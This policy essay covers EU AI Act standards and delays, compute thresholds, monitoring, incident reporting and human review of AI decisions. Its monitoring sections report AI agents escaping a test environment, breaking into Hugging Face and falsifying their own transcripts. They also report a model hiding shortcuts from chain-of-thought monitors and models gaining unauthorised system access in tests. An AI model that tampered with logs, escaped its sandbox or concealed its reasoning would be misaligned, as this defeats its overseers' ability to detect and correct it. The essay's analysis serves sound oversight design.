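The EU's AI Act leaves much of its technical content to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, the JRC, explains that the Commission then assesses each standard and publishes it in the EU's Official Journal. A developer who follows a published standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume the system meets the corresponding legal duty. Developers may comply in some other way, but then they have to demonstrate compliance themselves.

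The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force. The work went slowly, and according to the JRC, committees struggled to agree even on which documents they needed. They also could not simply adopt existing international standards, because most of these protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the people AI affects. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes the emergency measures that the delay had prompted by October 2025. Small groups of experts could finish the drafts, and a standard that won its vote at the public comment stage could be published without the usual final vote.

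The standard on human oversight that is to support Article 14 of the Act was reorganised during drafting. In February 2026 the German engineering association VDE, in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), still described a single document, EN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. By May, Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from two of the European standards organisations, covered only logging. Human oversight is now in Part 3, the draft prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published that draft in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October 2026.

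DIN's published contents list is promising. It has headings for how quickly an overseer must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and moving a system to a safe state (one in which stopping it does no further harm). The JRC had asked for a standard of this kind, with verifiable outcomes and criteria for testing whether oversight reduces risk. The standard's usefulness will depend largely on whether the final text sets a pass mark for the automation-bias test or only requires developers to run one.

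Meanwhile the EU postponed its deadlines for high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, acknowledges that late standards and late national arrangements for supervision and assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products with their own safety rules from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

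Even the new timetable is tight. The Act's quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), went out for comment in October 2025 and is scheduled for publication in January 2027, fifteen months later. The gap for the risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is just under eleven months. If the oversight standard takes eleven to fifteen months from August 2026, it will appear between July and November 2027. Before December, the Commission must then assess it and developers must redesign their systems.

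The EU's legislators set the date of a duty in law but left its practical content to standards committees that they could not order to finish. When the standards were late, this became an argument for delaying the duty. Two precautions would have weakened that argument. Duties could have started on time if an inspector can check them without a standard, such as the duty to give a named person the power to stop the system. The law could also have required the Commission to issue interim rules if a standard missed its deadline. The Act already allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when standards fail to arrive, but does not require it to.

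### How a number in a statute ages

Laws on frontier models need a way to identify them, and most have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word fragments in its training text. For example, a model with 500 billion adjustable values trained on 30 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations (a nine followed by 25 zeros). This is just below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, but well above the 10²⁵ at which the EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk".

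Training compute appealed to legislators as a measure for good reasons. A developer can calculate it before training starts, it requires no judgement about what the model can do, and it spares small firms. But it measures what goes into a model, and developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of computing.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that this count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply to that post notes that "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the figure. A statute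 with a 10²⁶ threshold may well still cover Anthropic if one model above the threshold brings in the whole company, but if the duties apply to each model separately, several of the most capable models in the world are exempt from them.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish supports lowering the training-compute threshold, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal more credible than a company's advice on its own regulation usually is.

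A lower compute threshold will also become outdated. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. Cutting the threshold tenfold would postpone the problem by roughly fifteen months.

### Other thresholds, and how to update them

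| Trigger | Advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer knows it before training | Efficient models |
| Capability, as measured in tests | Closest to the danger itself | Dangers that nobody has a test for; anything that happens before the tests |
| Spending or revenue | Auditors already check company accounts | Cheap but dangerous models |
| Use, such as the number of customers | Reflects how many people a fault could reach | Models that a developer uses only internally |

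Capability is the best trigger in principle but the hardest to specify. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns in the second stage, when developers train it to solve problems and write code, so a model could become considerably more dangerous while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

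Since each trigger misses something different, a law should cover any model or developer that meets at least one of them. King finds that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, does the opposite. Its strictest tier applies only to developers that pass both a revenue and a spending threshold, so a research company with no revenue could spend enormous sums and stay outside that tier.

King also criticises the bill for letting an official raise its compute threshold but not lower it. This made sense if each generation of frontier models would need more compute than the last. Judging by the 2026 Claude models, lowering the threshold now seems more urgent. The EU Act is more flexible because the Commission may amend the threshold and designate individual models that fall below it.

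The regulator may not use its power to update the compute threshold, so the statute should specify what happens if it does nothing. The statute could require the regulator to review the threshold every six months and publish its reasons, and provide that the threshold halves each year unless the regulator decides otherwise. A falling threshold will eventually cover harmless models. That is tolerable if crossing it triggers only a light duty, such as notifying the regulator and running a set of tests, and heavier duties depend on the test results.

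### The case against delegation

Critics of delegation object first that the people who write the detail are not accountable to voters. Few citizens will hear of prEN 18229-3, and those who want to read the German edition of the draft must pay at least €105.20. The emergency measures of 2025 removed a vote from an already obscure process. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make that process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

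There are partial remedies. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) points out that the public comment stage is open to stakeholders who do not belong to a standards body. However, commenting on a technical draft takes time and expertise that a patients' group may not have. In a 2024 case about standards for toys and other products, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. The Commission has also proposed a new regulation on standardisation, and Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) reports that it includes new rules on transparency and inclusiveness. A legislature can settle the simplest point itself by refusing legal effect to any standard that people cannot read free of charge.

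Capture by industry is a more serious worry, because companies can pay experts to attend drafting meetings for years and few charities or unions can. *Bias Baked In* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that more than half the members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. The presumption of conformity makes capture more harmful, because if industry writes a weak standard, the presumption protects everyone who follows it. In the employment cases, American judges drifted into deferring to employers' own procedures, whereas European law instructs authorities to defer to the standard.

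Companies lobby parliaments too, so keeping the detail in the statute would not shut them out. Open membership lists, paid places for people who represent those affected, and a regulator with its own engineers would all help. So would a provision that the presumption lapses for any system that fails a planted-fault test like the one in the benefits clause, because a company whose reviewers were missing errors could not then rely on having followed the standard.

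Courts can also undo vague delegation. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that judges must interpret ambiguous statutes without deferring to the agencies that administer them. An American regulator that interpreted "appropriate human oversight" as a 5% error limit would have a weak legal case. But the Court accepted that Congress may expressly give an agency discretion. "The regulator shall set, by regulation, the highest permissible error rate" is therefore much safer than a vague duty from which the regulator must infer a limit.

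How much a legislature should delegate depends on who will receive the power. It can leave most of the numbers to a well-staffed and independent regulator. If the regulator is weak, or belongs to the government that runs the system, the legislature should put more into the statute, even if that makes the rules somewhat crude. Australia's government disregarded the law on fortnightly income for years. But because the rule was in an act of parliament, ministers could not quietly amend it to fit the software, and people with Robodebt debts could rely on it in court.

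## Requiring monitoring and incident reports

A limit in a statute protects people only if somebody notices when a system exceeds it. The agency behind Robodebt had plenty of evidence that its debts were wrong, including tribunal rulings, but no one had a duty to look for the pattern. A monitoring clause creates that duty, and it must specify what the system records, how long the records are kept, who reads them, what triggers an alert, who must respond, and what the regulator must be told and when. The aviation and nuclear power sectors settled most of these questions decades ago, often after an accident, and AI law so far includes only some of their answers.

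### Records that outlast the problem

Airliners carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. On modern American airliners, the data recorder stores at least 88 kinds of measurement, such as altitude and engine power, and keeps the last 25 hours. The voice recorder has usually kept only the last two hours. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off. The pilots landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the emergency. Congress passed a law that year requiring 25-hour voice recorders.

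Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules that contain all three articles.

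Keeping records for six months is probably long enough for software that looks for bleeding in head scans, because a missed bleed usually becomes obvious within days. Six months is too short for hiring software, because a tendency to reject older applicants might show up only after a year of decisions, and an applicant who sues will need the records for even longer. A legislator can avoid guessing by tying the retention period to the time people have to complain or go to court.

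The clause should also list what goes into the log. For the benefits agency, that means the data behind each proposed debt, the version of the software, its output, what the officer saw on screen and what the officer decided. The version matters because developers update software often, and an investigator who tests the current version may not reproduce last year's error.

An AI agent may be able to tamper with the logs of its own actions, whereas an aircraft cannot tamper with its flight recorder. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts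 it evaluated contained some successful falsification. The falsifications were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. A statute should therefore require developers to store an agent's logs where the agent cannot change them.

### Who or what reads the records

Airlines use data from ordinary flights to look for safety problems before they cause a crash. Software flags flights that exceed a limit, for example with a steep approach or a hard landing, and analysts examine them. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, requires airlines to run such programmes for large aircraft.

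Article 72 of the EU Act has a similar aim. It obliges the developer of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, according to a written plan. This is a management-based rule, with the usual weakness that a developer can write an undemanding plan. The developer also depends on its customers for much of the data. Article 26 obliges deployers to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions.

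AI agents produce far more than people can read. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a typical arrangement in which one AI model reviews another's actions and the text in which it plans them. The reviewing model can stop an action or call a person. According to the institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many of these monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

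Anthropic has published figures for one such technique, which looks for customers who misuse its models. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a model assess the safety of each conversation immediately after responding. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger screening system classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't account for harm that both systems missed. Having a model report on its own conversations is also better suited to detecting misconduct by customers than by the model itself.

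### How training can spoil a warning sign

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text can reveal a plan to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers monitor chains of thought alongside other safety methods, but warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that its usefulness may be fragile.

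Google has since shown how a developer can damage this signal by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

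*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's technical report. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common during the run. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which points to the penalty as the cause. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

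Training a model against a warning sign can remove the sign without fixing the problem. A statute can therefore forbid developers to train a model against the signals that its monitors rely on, and require them to tell the regulator if they do so by accident. Similarly, if a manager's bonus depends on a low number of incidents, staff will report fewer of them.

Such a ban would only slow the decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Both abilities tend to improve as AI progresses. The paper calls them imperfect measures but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. AISI's tests of unreleased models also indicate that several properties that make monitoring possible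 are weakening. A law that required companies to "monitor the chain of thought" could therefore become as outdated as a compute threshold. It would be safer to require a company to catch a set share of planted misbehaviour and let it choose the technique.

One alternative is interpretability, which inspects the calculations inside the model. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic considers this more urgent because its newest models can do more thinking without writing it down. The company already uses interpretability-based monitors, but said in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Legislators should accept these monitors as an additional check but reject any plan that depends on them alone.

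### The arithmetic of alarms

Every monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and the choice of threshold determines how many people the company must employ to review alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. The company then gets 9 true alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

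If a person needs ten minutes to check an alarm, 1,009 alarms take 168 hours. At six hours of careful reading per shift, the company needs 28 reviewers on duty every day, or about 40 on the payroll if each works five days a week. With only three on duty, each alarm gets about a minute. A reviewer who closed every alarm without reading it would be right 99% of the time, so the habit won't show up in ordinary accuracy figures.

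With a false-alarm rate of 1%, as in Anthropic's experiment, a million harmless actions would produce 10,000 false alarms and require about 280 reviewers on duty. (Zhang and colleagues counted conversations, which are longer than single actions, so the comparison is rough.)

A second automatic monitor can reduce the reviewers' load. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones, about 8 true and 50 false alarms remain, which two reviewers can handle. But the company then misses two harmful actions a day instead of one. These figures also hold only if the second monitor makes different mistakes from the first. The five models that Fang and colleagues used to check a bleed detector often made the same errors as the detector, which suggests that the real gain would be smaller.

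Sorting alarms by urgency also helps. Early in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than 100 alarms sounded, and the operators had no way to separate the important ones from the rest. A company can make its agents wait for approval before a few kinds of hard-to-reverse actions, such as deleting a database, and let reviewers deal with less urgent alarms later.

Random sampling works well for finding wrong debts but is almost useless for finding the harmful actions such a monitor misses. In the original example, one harmful action a day escapes detection. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen actions every day would expect to find one of these about every three years. The company instead has to plant harmful-looking actions and count how many the monitor catches.

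A statute can require a company to tell the regulator how many alarms its monitor raises per day, how long reviewers spend on each, how many reviewers it has, and what share of planted test actions are caught. The regulator can then use the first three figures to check whether there are enough reviewers to spend the reported time on every alarm. The statute shouldn't set a false-alarm rate, because a company can always reduce false alarms by making its monitor less sensitive.

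### Deciding the response in advance

An alarm is of little use if the person who receives it must first persuade a manager that it matters. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced in 2000, power plants report a set of performance indicators every quarter. Each indicator is rated green, white, yellow or red, from least to most concerning. One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (most of a year). Up to three is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red.

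The colours determine what the NRC does next. A plant with only green indicators gets the normal inspections. A single white indicator leads to an extra inspection of how the operator diagnosed and corrected the problem. A yellow one leads to a broader inspection, and a red one leads to an examination of the whole plant. If the NRC judges performance unacceptable, the plant is not allowed to operate. The operator knows all this beforehand, which makes it harder to argue that a given breach is a special case.

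A hospital could use the same scheme for its bleed detector. For example, it might set the green limit at two missed bleeds per 1,000 scans. Above two, the senior radiologist would have to find the cause within a week. Above four, an outside examiner would investigate, and above eight, the hospital would switch the software off. The clause should also name a deputy to act when the senior radiologist is away.

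Indicators can stay green while a problem they do not measure becomes serious. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick. The plant's indicators had been green, but none of them measured corrosion of the lid. There had been other signs, including air filters that clogged with corrosion products far more often than usual, but staff kept replacing the filters without tracing the cause. The NRC also colour-codes its inspectors' findings, so that its response does not depend entirely on the operator's figures. An AI regulator would need its own inspectors for the same reason.

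Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer with reason to consider that a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay. This duty is useful, but the deployer decides what counts as a sufficient reason, so a numerical trigger would make it easier to enforce.

### What the regulator must hear, and when

American nuclear plants must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quickly about significant events, because the NRC may have to act to protect the public or answer questions from people who are alarmed. The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72) sets three deadlines. An operator has one hour to report a declared emergency or an emergency departure from the plant's licensed operating limits, four hours to report a shutdown that those limits require,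 and eight hours to report, for example, that the plant's main safety barriers have seriously deteriorated.

Two of the rule's details would be valuable in AI law. First, the operator must report the loss of a large part of the control room's instruments within eight hours, even if the reactor is running normally. An equivalent AI rule would make a developer tell the regulator whenever its monitoring fails. Second, after the first call, the operator must immediately report whether its countermeasures are working and any information about "plant behavior that is not understood". Operators of AI systems often face behaviour they do not understand, and a reporting rule should make them report it without waiting for an explanation.

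The EU's deadlines are much longer. The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets out the Act's rules on serious incidents. These are incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A developer must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. It must do so no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died, or two days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that a developer may send an incomplete report first. During the investigation, the developer may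 not change the system in ways that could affect the analysis without informing the authorities.

California's SB 53, as published on the legal database CounselStack, requires a developer of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer indicates on the reporting form whether the incident involved a model in internal use. The Office must review these reports, but the reporting section sets no deadline for the review and requires no action afterwards. The 72-hour reporting deadline in the federal FRONTIER Act bill falls between California's two deadlines.

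The table includes aviation's confidential reporting system, which collects near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants (10 CFR 50.72) | A list of specific events | 1, 4 or 8 hours | NRC Operations Center | Compulsory if the event could have disabled a vital safety function |
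| US aviation (confidential reports) | Anything the reporter considers unsafe | None, but 10 days to qualify for protection from penalties | NASA | The main purpose; voluntary |
| EU AI Act (Article 73) | Serious harm or breach of rights | 15, 10 or 2 days | Authority in the country where it happened | Not covered |
| California (SB 53) | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police | Mostly not covered |

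Companies can fairly object that early reports are often wrong and distract the engineers who are trying to fix the problem. The NRC therefore asks for little in the first call and lets operators retract a report if the event doesn't qualify. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) also removed events with little or no safety significance from the list of reportable events, 17 years after the original rule. AI law could take the same approach by requiring a first notice of a few lines within hours and a full report within weeks, with regular reviews of which incidents must be reported.

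### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington struck a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had descended too early because they and the air traffic controllers understood an instruction differently. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

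The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over handling the reports. NASA removes identifying details, then issues warnings about the hazards it finds. A pilot who reports within ten days generally escapes a penalty for an unintentional violation, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received about two million reports.

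Nobody can say how many crashes voluntary incident reporting has prevented in aviation, because the industry introduced many other safety measures in the same decades. The reports also can't be used to calculate accident rates, since people choose whether to file them. They are useful for revealing hazards that nobody thought to measure.

AI law mostly responds to harm after it occurs. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during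 security tests. Regulators need reports of such incidents from every developer, including those that would prefer not to disclose them.

If operators had to report every near miss, the regulator would receive too many trivial reports. The nuclear rule sensibly requires an operator to report a condition that could have prevented a safe shutdown, but not the failure of a single component if a backup in the same system was working. On that principle, a hospital would log, but not have to report, a bleed that the software missed and the radiologist caught. A developer would have to report an agent that got past every safeguard and failed only because the server it attacked was offline. Engineers, radiologists and debt officers could also raise any concern through a separate channel that is voluntary and confidential. An organisation with no power to punish them should run it.

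### Signs that the monitoring has failed

A company that reports no incidents may be running its system well or may not be looking for incidents, so the regulator can compare it with similar companies. If nine hospitals using the same software each report about 20 missed bleeds a year and a tenth reports none, the regulator should inspect the tenth first. Praising or rewarding a low count would be a mistake, as Google's training run illustrates.

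When staff close alarms without reading them, they leave traces in the log. An inspector can look for alarms closed within seconds or in large batches at the end of a shift, and for reviewers who have not escalated anything in months. Planted alarms are a stronger test, because the inspector knows which ones deserved a response.

The most serious gaps are often in systems that nobody monitors. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Henry quotes, estimated that the company's monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier if it had been running. OpenAI was assessing its own tool, but a better monitor would not have helped either if nobody had turned it on. In October 2026, METR's "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems" reported that the company's monitoring had not covered some training runs, and OpenAI has since extended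 it to all training runs of its most capable models.

A statute can require each company to keep a list of every AI system it runs, including those in training, testing and internal use, and to state which monitor covers each. An inspector can compare the list with the company's computing bills. If a system appears in the bills but not on the list, the company is in breach, and the inspector can establish this without expert judgement.

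### Privacy and secrecy

Monitoring an AI system usually means monitoring people as well. The hospital's logs contain patients' scans and show how quickly each radiologist works. A chatbot's logs may contain confessions, medical questions and business plans. A large store of these logs attracts hackers, and an employer could use them to discipline staff for reasons unrelated to safety.

Pilots raised similar objections to cockpit voice recorders. The United States responded by limiting how the recordings may be used. Accident investigators may release relevant parts of a transcript but not the audio, and the FAA may not use a recording to penalise the crew. An AI statute can similarly restrict logs to safety purposes, bar their use in performance reviews, require a record of who opens them and set a date for deletion. It can also let companies store less data. For example, a hospital can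 count overrides using the software's output and the radiologist's decision, without storing the patient's name.

These limits only partly answer the objection. An investigator will still have to read suspicious conversations, and most of the people whose conversations a monitor flags may have done nothing wrong. That is a reason to collect less where the possible harm is small. For example, software that suggests films does not need the same logs as software that raises debts.

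Developers worry that incident reports could reveal trade secrets or help attackers get around a safeguard. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services only has to publish an anonymised yearly summary. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will not name companies, so readers will not be able to tell which developers have reported nothing.

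The NRC, by contrast, routinely posts event notifications on its website that name the plant but leave out sensitive security information. Nuclear plants have secrets at least as dangerous as those of AI companies, so the need for secrecy cannot justify withholding everything. A legislature could require companies to give the regulator the full report at once, and require the regulator to publish the company's name, the type of incident and the date of the repair. The regulator would withhold technical details until the company had fixed the weakness. If some details would still help attackers after the repair, the regulator could keep them confidential and show them to a legislative committee in private.

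## Requiring human review of AI decisions

Human review means that a person checks an individual AI output and can change it before or after it takes effect. Monitoring can show that a bank's software rejects too many good borrowers, but a rejected applicant wants a person to look at their own application. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI, and the EU has included it in both its data protection law and its AI Act. Review protects people only if reviewers have time to read the cases and are good enough at the task to notice when the software is wrong, and few laws set a standard for either.

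### What the AI Act asks of developers and deployers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The developer can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The table applies these to a bank officer who uses credit-scoring software.

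| Ability | For the bank officer | What Article 14 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that scores are less reliable for people who have just moved to the country | How much training this takes, and whether anyone tests the result |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that people tend to go along with a score | Whether awareness has to change any decisions |
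| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 70 is a probability or a rank | Which explanations the screen must show |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Approving a loan despite a low score | Whether the officer has time to find a reason to |
| Intervene in the system, or stop it in a safe state | Suspending the scoring, so that applications wait for a person | Who may decide this, and how quickly |

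Article 26 applies to the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. These requirements cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs, but they don't rule out giving the overseer a sales target that conflicts with careful checking.

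Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a share of errors that reviewers should catch, and neither requires a person to look at every decision. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A bank that gives one officer 1,500 applications a day can therefore argue that it has assigned a competent, trained and authorised person. An opposing lawyer could reply that nobody can oversee decisions "effectively" at that speed, and that "necessary support" includes time. A court will have to settle the point unless the European standard on human oversight, still in draft, sets numbers first. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence of oversight.

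Time pressure changes how people review. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI marked badly.

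The AI Act only requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, so the duty is weaker than it looks. An on-screen warning might satisfy it even if the warning changed no decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the focus on developers neglects causes of the bias in the deployer's workplace, and question whether the law should mandate awareness alone.

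Article 14 sets a numerical requirement only for remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would miss 40% of false matches, and they make their mistakes independently, both would miss 16%. But two people comparing the same pair of similar faces will often make the same mistake, so the gain is smaller. Legislators may also waive the second check if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do especially serious harm.

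### When the human step is only nominal

An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

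The word "solely" appears to let an organization avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance that requires human involvement to be more than "a token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. To apply this guidance, a regulator still has to find out what the reviewer does in practice.

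The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. The company outlined its method but kept the details secret. It also pointed out that lenders made the decisions, which would mean that SCHUFA itself had made no automated decision.

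The Court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan "in almost all cases". The Court held that because lenders drew so strongly on the score, calculating it was itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in people's legal protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the bank generally could not explain it.

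As Verfassungsblog (2023) emphasises, the ruling rested on a finding about how banks behaved. Legislators can copy that approach by defining an automated decision according to what happens in practice, regardless of who is supposed to decide under the organisation's procedures. The Court did not specify how often a person must depart from a score for the decision to count as theirs. Any single figure would mislead, because a careful officer who uses very accurate software will agree with it almost every time. To distinguish careful agreement from rubber-stamping, a regulator needs to know how long the officer took, what they looked at and how many errors they missed.

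### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, a large American health insurer. A Cigna system called PXDX checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was one the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, a company doctor could reject the claim in a batch with many others, without opening the patient's file. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each claim.

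Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PXDX as a simple tool that matches codes, involves no AI and speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It also pointed out that the review happened after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. These are fair corrections to any account of an AI withholding treatment, but they don't explain how a doctor could exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds. A patient whose claim Cigna rejected could also still receive the bill.

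California responded with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. The law bars an insurer's "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another suitably qualified professional may decide medical necessity, and they must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The state can also inspect the software.

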